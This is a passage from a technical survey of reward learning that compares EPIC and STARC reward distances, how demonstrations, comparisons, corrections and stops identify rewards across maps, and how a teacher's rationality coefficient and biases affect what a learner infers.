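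Teacher errors provide information about the size of the reward. At β = 1, a noisy teacher prefers the direct route to the detour 88% of the time. If the true reward were twice as large, the figure would be 98%. A teacher who never errs would choose the direct route every time in both cases, so the learner could not tell how large the reward is. Learning from errors works only if there are enough repeated answers to measure the error rate and the errors follow the formula.

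Skalse and colleagues show that most of these ambiguities are harmless if the aim is to find the best policy on the same map. Error-free comparisons are an exception when moves involve chance, because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. Suppose a teacher ranks three outcomes worth 0, 4 and 10. The ranking would be the same if the middle one were worth 6. But an agent choosing between the middle outcome and an even chance of the other two should gamble if the middle one is worth 4 and not if it is worth 6.

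### EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores shaping and scale, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The calculation begins by converting each reward to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, A is a random action, and E is the average over these draws. With no discounting, the formula takes the reward for a move, adds the average reward for moves out of the state the move enters, and subtracts both the average for moves out of the state it leaves and the overall average.

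To apply this to the corridor, treat cell 3 as a place where the agent stays and earns nothing. The averages include moves that the corridor doesn't allow, such as jumping from cell 1 to cell 3, so these need rewards too. Let them follow the same rules as the real moves. Under the original reward, the average for moves out of cell 1 is 2.33, as it is for cell 2, and the overall average is 1.56. Under the shaped reward, the averages for cells 1 and 2 are 9 and −11, and the overall average is again 1.56. The step from 1 to 2 then has the same canonical value in both cases:

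- original: −1 + 2.33 − 2.33 − 1.56 = −2.56
- shaped: 19 − 11 − 9 − 1.56 = −2.56

The same happens for every other move, so the canonical rewards are identical.

Next, the experimenter chooses a coverage distribution, which determines how much each move counts, and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over those moves. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones.

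A low distance does not always mean low regret. In the next table, each learner has made one mistake about the corridor. All moves count equally towards the distance, and an episode ends after 20 moves if the agent hasn't reached the goal.

| Learned reward | EPIC distance | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original with the shaping added | 0 | 0 |
| Original with −20 for entering cell 1 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Original with +1.9 for entering cell 2 | 0.14 | 0 |
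| Original with +2.1 for entering cell 2 | 0.16 | 18 |

The reward with the largest distance still sends the agent straight to the goal. A bonus of 2.1 gives the round trip from cell 2 to cell 1 and back a small net gain in learned reward, so the agent shuttles until its last move and collects a true reward of −10 instead of 8. With a bonus of 1.9, the round trip has a small net loss. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric account of this kind of sudden change, in which harm begins when the angle between the true and learned rewards passes a critical threshold and the optimal policy switches.

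Gleave and colleagues proved that regret is at most 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward and K depends on how well the coverage distribution matches the moves that the optimal policies make. Regret must therefore shrink to zero as the distance D does, even on untested maps. At moderate distances, the bound is too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.9 and equal coverage, a distance of 0.16 in the corridor guarantees only that regret is below roughly 2,000, but an agent could lose at most about 17.

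In practice, the distance was more useful than the bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested four learned rewards in a continuous maze, then moved the wall and trained new agents on the same rewards. In the changed maze, agents trained on the two rewards with distances below 0.07 got returns between −5 and −7, about the same as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the two rewards with distances above 0.5 got returns between −22 and −29.

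However, the result can depend heavily on the coverage distribution. They also designed a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except for a large false payoff at one distant spot. Agents trained on Mirage did very badly, yet its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 with moves sampled from a random agent, which rarely reached the spot. The distance was 0.397 with moves sampled from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

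*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that computing the canonical form requires evaluating the learned reward on moves unlike those in its training data, including impossible ones. The learned reward may be inaccurate on those moves.

Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of alternatives, STARC metrics, that account for how moves work on a map and ignore differences in how a reward is divided among a move's possible outcomes. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. EPIC has no such guarantee, because a reward can contain large numbers even when all policies earn nearly the same. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78, compared with 0.86 for a STARC metric using the same norm. But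 a STARC distance depends on the map's transitions, so an experimenter has to recompute it for each new map.

### Low error with high regret

Another common score measures how accurately the learned reward fits the data. It can be misleading because an agent looks for the highest predicted reward, even in places the data barely cover. Suppose a learner has seen 10,000 moves, only one of which entered a side cell. If it overestimates the reward of that move by 100 and is right about all the others, its average error is 0.01, but an agent using this reward may go to the side cell at every opportunity.

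McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, observed this problem in a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The agent that supplied trajectories during learning mostly stayed in the inner room, so the data included little from the outer room, and the neural network sometimes assigned it high rewards. They then froze each learned reward and computed a new policy from it. Some of the new policies did better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five networks removed these failures and hardly changed the original agent's performance.

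The choice of which agent to score can reverse a ranking. In a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues gave the original agent more training between rounds of feedback. Its return rose, but the return of new agents trained on the resulting reward fell. They suggest that the better-trained agent produced too few examples of poor behaviour for the reward network to learn from. They found no significant effect of this kind in their grid experiments.

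Accuracy is also a weak guide for reward models that score language-model outputs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and the performance of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) suggests that one possible reason is that the reward model scores outputs from the language model during training, and these can differ substantially from the benchmark examples.

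## How the number of queries and the layout of the map change the ranking

On one small grid, Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward most when there were only a few queries of each kind, but comparisons narrowed it down most when queries were unlimited. When they taught rewards across many maps, carefully selecting the maps and queries nearly removed the differences between kinds of feedback.

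### From one query to twenty

The small grid has white cells, grey cells and a terminal cell where the run ends. The reward has two weights, one for each colour, so every candidate reward is a point in a disk. Each inequality cuts the disk in half through its centre, and the rewards that satisfy several inequalities form a wedge. Larian and colleagues drew queries at random, measured the wedge's share of the disk, and averaged that share over 100 draws.

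With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest wedge, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. The order was the same for every number of queries tested, from 1 to 20. A single demonstration left only a thin wedge because it supplies many inequalities at once. Comparisons improved steadily with more queries and came close to demonstrations at about 15. Corrections and stops levelled off with much wider wedges.

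Each comparison, correction or stop supplies one inequality, and the first useful inequality of any type leaves exactly half of the disk. The three types can therefore differ only in how often a query adds nothing and how much the cuts vary in direction. If the cuts fell at uniformly random angles, n of them would leave 1/(n + 1) of the disk on average, which is a sixth after five cuts and about 5% after twenty. Corrections and stops fall behind because their repeated queries cut along similar directions.

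### Why comparisons win with unlimited queries

On the same grid, Larian and colleagues then worked out the region that remains after every possible query of one kind. Comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Demonstrations drop to third because once the teacher has demonstrated the best behaviour from every starting cell, another demonstration adds no information, whereas comparisons can still rank the inferior routes.

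Three propositions make this precise, one for each alternative to comparisons, and their proofs share two steps. First, a comparison can pair any two trajectories, so comparisons can supply every inequality that the alternative can. Unlimited comparisons therefore rule out every reward that the alternative rules out. Second, some comparisons supply inequalities that the alternative cannot, so comparisons rule out more rewards.

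Demonstrations don't rank two trajectories that are both worse than the best (Proposition 1). Corrections don't rank trajectories that start in different cells, because a correction changes a route but not its starting cell (Proposition 2). A stop compares a run only with a halted copy of itself, so their feature counts can differ only in features found along that run (Proposition 3).

The earlier rug room shows the size of the gap. Of its four trajectories, A goes around the rug (true return 2), B crosses it (0), C leaves dirt (1), and D stays at the start (0). A demonstration only places A first. Unlimited comparisons also place C above B and D, so the penalty for dirt can be at most twice the penalty for a rug cell and at most the value of the goal.

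| Unlimited feedback in the rug room | Strict preferences it reveals | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | A over B, C and D; C over B and D | 5% |
| Corrections | The same five | 5% |
| Demonstrations | A over B, C and D | 12.5% |
| Stops | None | 100% |

Stops provide no information here because D is the only halted trajectory and it is no better than any of the others. Corrections match comparisons because all four trajectories start in the same cell.

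Adding a second starting cell separates comparisons from corrections. Suppose route F starts there, crosses one rug cell and leaves two patches of dirt on its way to the goal, for a return of −1. A comparison between B and F shows that B is better, so the penalty for a rug cell is at most twice the penalty for a patch of dirt. No correction can turn B into F. A reward function with −1 for rug, −0.1 for dirt and 0.5 for the goal is consistent with every possible correction from both starting cells, but it ranks F above B.

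The propositions measure the other kinds of feedback only against comparisons. By the same reasoning, corrections rank above demonstrations, because a teacher with unlimited corrections can turn every inferior route into the best one from the same start. That reasoning doesn't determine the order of demonstrations and stops, because a stop can rank two inferior trajectories, which a demonstration never does. The order of these last two kinds comes from the example grid.

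### What the proofs assume

The proofs establish that comparisons are at least as informative as the other kinds of feedback. The claim that they are strictly more informative needs an added assumption, very close to the conclusion itself, that some comparison rules out rewards which the other kind leaves in. Larian and colleagues list conditions under which this assumption holds, and for corrections, one is that the map has at least two starting cells. If every run starts in the same cell, unlimited corrections and unlimited comparisons leave the same region of possible rewards.

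The proof also needs the assumption for stops. Each stop concerns only one run, but a teacher with unlimited stops can halt every run on the map, and together these runs may visit every feature. So the full set of stops isn't necessarily weaker just because each stop is limited to one run.

Even the first step of the proof for demonstrations can fail when two routes tie for the highest return. If the routes have different feature counts and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner can conclude that their returns are equal. No comparison can show this, because the proposition counts only strict preferences as comparisons. Such ties almost never arise when an experimenter draws the weights at random, but they can when the experimenter sets the weights by hand.

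All three propositions require an error-free teacher. If the teacher sometimes errs, feedback only shifts the learner's probabilities, so listing the inequalities each kind of feedback can supply is no longer enough to determine which kind is more informative.

They also let the teacher compare any two trajectories, including ones that no agent would produce. On a 25×25 grid, the shortest routes between opposite corners alone form about 5 × 10²⁶ pairs. Most of the answers would be redundant, but someone still has to find the pairs that would be informative. In practice, the learner usually shows the teacher pairs from its own recent behaviour, which may never include the informative ones.

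Whether moves involve chance matters more. The propositions treat a demonstration as the best single trajectory, which is correct when every move succeeds, as in all of the paper's experiments. When moves involve chance, a demonstrator chooses between gambles. In the earlier example with outcomes worth 0, 4 and 10, a demonstrator might give up the middle outcome for an even chance of the other two. That choice shows that the middle outcome is worth less than the average of the others, which no number of error-free comparisons between outcomes can show. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some tasks error-free comparisons never provide enough information to recover the best policies. On such a map, unlimited demonstrations would reveal more than unlimited comparisons about which policies are best.

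### Behavioural equivalence classes

Even when comparisons leave the smaller feasible region, the agent may not behave any better, because different rewards can make the same policy optimal. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) defines the behavioural equivalence class of a policy as the set of all rewards under which that policy is optimal. Larian and colleagues obtain their feasible region by generalising this idea to other kinds of feedback and to several maps.

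Brown and Niekum's example is a grid with two rows of three cells. The run ends in the top left cell, and the cell to its right is grey. Every white cell on a route, including the last, adds w₀ to the return, the grey cell adds w₁, and γ is 0.9. An agent in the top right corner can walk through the grey cell or take the longer way along the bottom row. The longer way is at least as good if

w₀(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀

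which simplifies to 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The white weight can't be positive either, because the agent would then put off ending the run to collect more reward. These two conditions define the whole class. The grey cell must be at least about two and a half times as bad as a white one, and any greater ratio fits equally well.

The class covers 6% of the disk, and one demonstration starting in the top right corner is enough to narrow the disk to it. A demonstration in the paper starts elsewhere and shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, which leaves 12.5% of the disk. If each comparison cut the disk at a random angle, it would take about 16 comparisons to get down to 6%. In Larian and colleagues' experiment on a similar grid, comparisons approached demonstrations at a similar number, 15 or so.

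Brown and Niekum then prove that any reward in the class has zero regret on that map, as long as it isn't the same in every state. Rewards that produce ties are another exception. In the rug room, a reward that gives 1 for the goal and 0 for rug or dirt makes A and B both optimal, so the agent might choose B and cross the rug. Without such ties, complete demonstrations already guarantee the best behaviour on the map where the teacher gave them, so narrowing the class further with comparisons can't lower the regret there.

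Unlimited comparisons can lead to lower regret than demonstrations on another map. If furniture blocks route A, the best remaining route is C, and every reward consistent with the comparisons ranks it best or tied for best. But the demonstrations are also consistent with a reward of −0.2 for rug, −1 for dirt and 0.5 for the goal, which would send the robot over the rug on route B, for a regret of 1.

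Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a score that takes the intended use into account. For feedback F and a use g, it is

I(F, g) = min over choices x of [max over feasible rewards r of L(r, x)]

where L is the loss from making choice x when r is the true reward. The learner makes the choice whose worst case is least bad, and the score is the loss in that worst case. They call this the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use.

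In the original rug room, demonstrations and comparisons both score 0, because A is best under every remaining reward. With A blocked, comparisons still score 0, but demonstrations score 1 if the weights have length 1 and the robot has to commit to one route. The demonstrations leave the same region of possible weights in both rooms, so the size of that region can't explain why their score changes.

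#### When a small region is misleading

A region can shrink to zero volume while the learner still lacks essential information. In 2012 Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes proposed choosing demonstrations one at a time, each time taking the one that reduces the region's volume most. Brown and Niekum point out that if a cell has two equally good actions and the teacher demonstrates both, the two inequalities combine into an equation, which confines the weights to a flat slice of the space. The slice has zero volume, so the program stops, even if it has no information about the other features.

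Brown and Niekum instead choose demonstrations to cover the boundaries of the equivalence class. They tested both methods on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features. At its most precise setting, the volume method stopped after an average of 8.5 demonstrated state-action pairs, and the resulting policy took a wrong action in 19% of states. Their method used an average of 17.2 pairs, and its policy took a wrong action in fewer than 1% of states. It ran in about a second, compared with nearly three hours for the volume method.

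### What one map cannot show

A harder limit on the ranking is that some information isn't available on a given map from any kind of feedback. On a map without lava, a learner can't determine the weight on lava. Even when a map contains a feature, its weight may be impossible to determine. Suppose a rug fills the only doorway to the goal. The robot either crosses one rug cell and reaches the goal or does neither, so feedback can determine only the sum of the two weights. If the true weights are −1 for rug and 2 for the goal, a learner could settle on 1 and 0 and still behave perfectly on this map. On a map with a second, bare doorway, it would choose the one with the rug, which is the wrong choice under the true weights.

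Larian and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this example. On any map, the differences in feature counts between pairs of possible trajectories can combine to form a set of directions in weight space. If a second map adds a direction to this set, then some reward is consistent with all possible feedback on the first map but not with feedback on the second.

The proof constructs the misleading reward from the part of the new direction that is at right angles to every direction available on the first map. Adding any multiple of this part to the true weights does not change any preference between trajectories on the first map, but a large enough multiple reverses a preference on the second. In the doorway example, this part is (1, −1), and adding it twice to the true weights (−1, 2) gives the faulty weights (1, 0).

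The paper illustrates the theorem with two grids that share white and grey features and a true reward but differ in layout. The rewards consistent with optimal behaviour form a narrow wedge on the first grid and a wider wedge, which contains the narrow one, on the second. A learner taught only on the second grid could therefore adopt a reward that fails on the first, while one taught on the first would behave well on both.

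But the grids don't quite match the theorem, which requires one grid to have a direction that the other lacks. Two inequalities in different directions bound each wedge, and with only two weights, these already span the whole plane, so neither grid has a direction missing from the other. The wedges differ because optimal demonstrations reveal more on one layout than on the other. In Brown and Niekum's grid, for example, the ratio of 2.539 depends on the length of the detour. If the way around were no longer than the way through, choosing it would show only that grey is no better than white.

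Larian and colleagues also drew 200 random layouts of 2×3 cells, 40 for each number of grey cells from one to five. Some layouts left a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much larger region. The layout determines how much an optimal route reveals, and so how large a lead demonstrations start with. This affects any ranking based on one grid, including their own ranking at five queries.

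### Teaching on several maps

Researchers had already studied using several maps as a remedy, mostly for demonstrations. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose how actions move an agent through a fixed set of states and then watch what the agent does. If the learner can choose any transitions, it can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, and the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. If it has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

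*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing agents with the same reward in two suitably different environments typically determines that reward up to an added constant. The result applies to agents whose choices include a known kind of randomness, so their suboptimal choices provide information that a perfect demonstrator's choices lack. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives conditions for recovering the reward from several experts who share it but face different transitions, and also describes cases where more experts don't resolve the ambiguity.

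*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) designed each new map based on the learner's remaining uncertainty. Combining demonstrations from these maps let the learner locate all the goal squares and most of the lava squares. Methods that learn from a single environment could fail when that environment changed slightly, even with abundant data.

#### Hand-written rewards have the same problem

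People who write rewards by hand also fit them to particular layouts. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to write a reward for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and had to work wherever the food and water were.

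When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the intended behaviour, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners and as far apart as possible. One participant gave a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. This worked when the corners were neighbouring, but when they were opposite, the agent's best policy was to stay hungry and keep drinking. In the 4×4 version, the longest walk from water to food was nine steps, and the agent had a 61% chance of becoming thirsty again in that time, so leaving the water to eat was not worth the risk.

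Most participants said they rated how good each condition was, without considering how the ratings would add up over time. An easy layout hides that mistake because the agent soon reaches the food anyway.

Booth and colleagues found that rewards could also fit one learning set-up too closely. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the real task. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost uncorrelated with the ranking at 0.8 (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid on an easy layout, 15 had already tried another reward that did substantially better with at least one standard algorithm.

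People wrote these rewards using their own judgement, so the percentages don't measure how often learned rewards fail. But they show that success on one layout is weak evidence that a reward is right, even when an expert wrote it and had only four numbers to choose.

### Selected queries against uniform ones

Brown and Niekum treat the choice of demonstrations as a machine teaching problem, in which a teacher who already knows the answer looks for the smallest set of examples that will lead the learner to it. In their case, the learner must reach a reward whose regret is below a chosen limit. Larian and colleagues extend this approach to four kinds of feedback and many maps in a method called Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT).

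The program first lists every distinct inequality that feedback on the teaching maps could supply. It picks the map that supplies the most inequalities, then repeatedly adds the map that supplies the most of those still missing, until the chosen maps cover the list. It then picks queries within those maps in the same way. Predicting the teacher's answers requires the true reward, so a learner couldn't use the program to choose its own questions. The results give an idea of how well each kind of feedback could work with an excellent teacher.

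They tested it on the 6×6 grids and the lava maps described earlier. Each set had 40 teaching maps and 10 held-out maps. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same number of queries at random across the teaching maps.

When the program selected the queries, all four kinds of feedback reached zero regret on the held-out 6×6 grids and close to zero on the held-out lava maps. With uniform queries, every kind left some regret in both sets. The selected queries covered the full list of inequalities, while the uniform queries covered only a small part of it. Pairing demonstrations with a second kind of feedback also brought regret close to zero with selected queries.

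With well-enough chosen queries, the differences between kinds of feedback therefore nearly disappeared. Much of the usual ranking must reflect how likely a random query of each kind is to be useful. A random comparison may well pair two routes with no important differences, but that is weak evidence of how much the best comparison could reveal.

However, the program kept selecting until it had covered the list, so each kind of feedback could use as many queries as it needed. Some of the difference between kinds moved from regret into cost. The number of maps the teacher had to use gives a partial measure of that cost:

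| Average number of maps used | 6×6, selected | 6×6, uniform | Lava, selected | Lava, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Demonstrations needed the fewest maps in both sets. Stops needed more than twice as many as demonstrations on the lava maps, but fewer than corrections or comparisons on the 6×6 grids, so even the ranking by number of maps needed depends on which maps are used. Selection reduced the number of maps only slightly overall. For corrections on the lava maps, selection and uniform teaching used practically the same number, but only uniform teaching left noticeable regret, so the benefit of selection there came from which maps and queries it chose.

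#### Stops against comparisons on the lava maps

According to Larian and colleagues, stops lead to lower regret under uniform teaching because they cluster just before the lava. By a rough calculation, if one random run in ten touches lava, only 18% of random pairs contain one run that touches it and one that doesn't. Nine random comparisons would then have a 17% chance of including no such pair, which would leave the learner with little evidence about the largest weight in the reward.

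Stops may also have done better because the learner received more of them. Uniform teaching used the same number of queries as HSCOT, which probably needed more stops than comparisons. If each uniform query was equally likely to come from any of the 40 teaching maps, it would take about 19 stops to reach 15.0 different maps and about 9 comparisons to reach 7.9, so the learner would have received roughly twice as many stops as comparisons. The result is good evidence that crude feedback can work well when it occurs near the main danger, but weaker evidence that a single stop is more useful than a single comparison.

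After selection, stops also remained the weakest kind of feedback by mean regret. Across all 50 lava maps, the rewards learned from selected demonstrations, comparisons and corrections had a mean regret of zero, while the reward learned from selected stops had a mean regret of 0.188. This is small, since the penalty for a single step next to lava is 2. Some regret probably remained because a stop can show that a route is worse than standing still, but can't directly compare two routes that are both worth finishing.

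## How teacher errors change which feedback is most informative

Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward at least as far as the other kinds of feedback they studied, but only if the teacher never errs. People do err, and may err more with one kind of feedback than another. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Gaurav Ghosal, Matthew Zurek, Daniel Brown and Anca Dragan found that a well-chosen comparison can be more informative than a demonstration when the teacher is unreliable, and that a learner with a wrong estimate of the teacher's reliability may ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

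In the Boltzmann model, the rationality coefficient β represents the teacher's reliability, and halving it has the same effect as halving every difference in return. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, halving β would lower a teacher's accuracy on a comparison from 90% to 75%. On a safety gridworld, the method in that paper did worse when the noise doubled but not when it rose by 10%.

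### Fitting β on known rewards

Many earlier researchers left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimated β from calibration data. They gave the teacher a reward that the learner also knew, collected the teacher's feedback, and chose the β that made this feedback most likely. For example, if a teacher compares pairs whose returns differ by 1, the best estimate of β is 1 when the teacher picks the better one 73% of the time and 0.1 when the teacher picks it only 52.5% of the time.

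The experiments used 10×10 grids with cells in four colours, some random movement, and a goal in the bottom right corner. Each reward was a vector of four numbers, one for each colour, scaled to length 1. Ghosal and colleagues represented the possible rewards with 1,000 candidates so that they could apply Bayes' rule exactly.

They tested demonstrations, comparisons and stops. In their version of a stop, the teacher sees the whole planned trajectory and picks when it should end, so the choice set contains every possible stopping time instead of two options. The run ends at the chosen time, so a halted robot collects no further reward or penalties.

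For each kind of feedback, the simulated teacher answered five queries on each of four calibration rewards, and the program fitted β to the answers. The teacher then answered five randomly chosen queries about a hidden reward. The learner took the probability-weighted average of the candidate rewards and planned a policy for it. The score was normalised regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for a policy no better than random moves.

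Ghosal and colleagues compared this learner with one that assumed β = 1 and one that knew the true β. The average error in the fitted β was only 0.05 to 0.06, and the fitted learner did about as well as the one that knew the true β. Assuming β = 1 led to much higher regret when the teacher was very unreliable, but did little harm when the teacher was more reliable than β = 1 implies.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

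Suppose a teacher compares two of the routes from the rug room, A with a true return of 2 and B with a true return of 0, and picks B by mistake. The assumed β determines how surprising this mistake is under the true reward:

| Assumed β | Probability of the mistake under the true reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.0000002% |

At β = 10, the learner nearly rules out the true reward after a single teacher error. By Proposition 3 in the paper, if the teacher's choice falls short of the best option, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−β × shortfall), so it shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

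According to Proposition 2, the learner becomes more confident as the assumed β increases. At β = 0 it learns nothing from an answer, and as β goes to infinity it keeps only the rewards under which the teacher's choice was the best one. The proof covers only these two extremes, and confidence doesn't always rise steadily between them. For example, if the only candidates are rug penalties of 1 and 3, a choice of A over B leaves them equally likely at both extremes but makes 3 slightly more likely at β = 1. But a learner with a high β usually ends up more certain, and if the teacher made a mistake, it will be certain of the wrong reward.

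Proposition 1 can fail because its proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which also depends on the reward. The proposition claims that the true reward remains a most likely explanation of a perfect teacher's choices whatever β the learner assumes, which would make a low β safe. Suppose the true weights are +1 for rug, +1 for dirt and −1 for the goal. A perfect teacher choosing among the four routes in the rug room would demonstrate B, which crosses two rug cells. At β = 1, B has a probability of 0.53 under the true reward and 0.81 under the weights +1, −1 and +1, so the learner would favour the wrong reward. With n options, the true reward still always gives a perfect teacher's choice a probability of at least 1/n, so the learner never comes close to ruling it out.

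The experiments suggest that underestimating β does so little harm partly because some errors in the learned weights don't affect behaviour. Underestimating β did make the results worse when Ghosal and colleagues scored the weights directly, by their squared distance from the true ones. They attribute the difference between the two scores to rewards that differ by a constant but lead to the same behaviour. The scale of the weights probably matters too. When the assumed β is low, halving it roughly halves every learned weight, which increases the squared error but doesn't change which route is best.

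*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact relationship between β and the scale of the reward for a common model of noisy demonstrators. The demonstrators' behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so a learner that assumes twice the true β can explain the same behaviour with a reward half as large. Ghosal and colleagues' candidate rewards all had a length of 1, so their learner could not compensate in this way. When it overestimated β, it had to account for the extra errors by changing the relative weights of the colours, which can change the route. Part of the harm Ghosal and colleagues measured may therefore come from fixing the size of the reward.

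Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues also found that underestimating β was safer than overestimating it, in a gridworld test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They chose four values of β, which produced behaviour ranging from random to near-perfect, and trained a learner with every combination of true and assumed value. They scored each learner on how much probability it gave to the best action, compared with the demonstrator. With few demonstrations, learners did best when they assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than it really was. With more demonstrations the pattern was less simple, but a slight underestimate was still generally better than an overestimate.

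### Teachers with systematic biases

People also make systematic mistakes, which a single β doesn't describe. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases by changing how the teacher calculates the value of a route. A myopic teacher discounts later rewards too heavily. A teacher with an extremal bias gives more weight to intense moments, and at the strongest setting judges a route only by the highest reward reached along it. An optimistic teacher overestimates the chance that moves turn out well, and a pessimistic one underestimates it. In each case, the teacher applied the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 to the distorted values.

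Fitting β reduced regret for myopic and extremal demonstrations, although a learner that knew the exact bias often did much better. For a teacher with both biases, normalised regret was 0.37 when the learner assumed β = 1, 0.11 when it fitted β, and 0.05 when it knew the biases. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.1, so the difference between them could be noise. Fitting β also helped with myopic and extremal teachers in a simulator of driving on a three-lane road.

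Fitting β did not help when the teacher was optimistic. A β fitted on calibration rewards is useful only if it also fits the hidden reward. The best-fitting β was nearly the same for every reward when the teacher was myopic, but it varied with the reward when the teacher was optimistic. With extreme optimism or pessimism, the Boltzmann model couldn't reproduce the teacher's behaviour well under any candidate reward.

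Even when the fit is stable and close, the learner may fail to identify the true reward. A severely myopic teacher, with a discount factor of 0.1, behaved almost exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts, but all the candidate rewards predicted this behaviour about equally well, so the learner couldn't tell which was true. A learner that knew about the myopia still did better. An experimenter who checks only how well the fitted model predicts the teacher would miss this problem.

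The same bias can also affect one kind of feedback but not another. A false belief about how moves work distorts a demonstration, because the teacher has to plan a route, but it doesn't affect a comparison between two finished runs. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated myopic comparisons, fitting β clearly helped, but only over a limited range of discount factors. Outside that range, even the learner that was given the true bias could not recover the reward well. For myopic stops, fitting β helped only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

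### Where comparisons overtake demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues also calculated the information gain of the best available query of each kind, for a teacher with the same β throughout. Demonstrations were most informative at high β, but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β, even though a teacher giving a demonstration chooses among all possible trajectories.

The rug room is small enough to show why. Let r, d and g be the weights on rug, dirt and the goal, and suppose each is +1 or −1 with equal odds. The four trajectories then have these returns:

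- A, around the rug: g
- B, across two rug cells: 2r + g
- C, leaving dirt: d + g
- D, staying at the start: 0

When β is small, exp(βR) is close to 1 + βR. With n options, the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(c | w) ≈ (1/n)·[1 + β(R(c) − R̄)]

where R̄ is the average return of the options under the weights w. Every trajectory's return averages to zero across the eight candidate rewards, so before seeing the answer, the learner gives each option a probability P(c) of about 1/n.

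Information gain is the average of ln(P(c | w)/P(c)) over the candidate rewards and the teacher's possible answers. If x stands for β(R(c) − R̄), the ratio inside the logarithm is about 1 + x. For one candidate reward, the average is therefore

(1/n)·Σ (1 + x)·ln(1 + x) ≈ (1/n)·Σ (x + x²/2)

The x terms add up to zero because they are deviations from an average. The remaining terms give

information ≈ (β²/2) × (average variance of return across the options)

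The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

For a demonstration, the squared returns of A, B, C and D average 1, 5, 2 and 0 over the eight candidates, so the overall mean is 2. The average return of the four options is (2r + d + 3g)/4, and its square averages (4 + 1 + 9)/16 = 0.875. The variance is the difference, 2 − 0.875 = 1.125.

For a comparison of B with D, the variance is the square of half the gap between them, (2r + g)²/4. This averages 5/4 = 1.25, so the comparison is about 11% more informative than the demonstration. B and D are often far apart, while A and C tend to fall between the extremes. A nearly random teacher who can demonstrate anything will pick A or C about half the time, and these choices usually provide weaker evidence.

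A teacher who never errs always demonstrates the best trajectory, which is B in all four cases where the rug's weight is positive. In the other four cases, A, C and D are each best once, and C and D tie once. If the teacher settles the tie at random, the probabilities of demonstrating A, B, C and D are 1/8, 1/2, 3/16 and 3/16. The entropy of these probabilities, which measures how uncertain the learner is about which trajectory the teacher will demonstrate, is 1.78 bits. The random choice in the tie accounts for 1/8 of a bit and gives no information about the reward, so the demonstration yields about 1.66 bits. A comparison has only two possible answers, so it yields at most 1 bit.

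Between these two cases, the full Boltzmann formula gives the following values:

| Teacher's β | Demonstration (bits) | Best comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0.0089 (B with D) |
| 0.4 | 0.120 | 0.124 (B with D) |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.47 (A with B) |
| No errors | 1.66 | 1 (either pair) |

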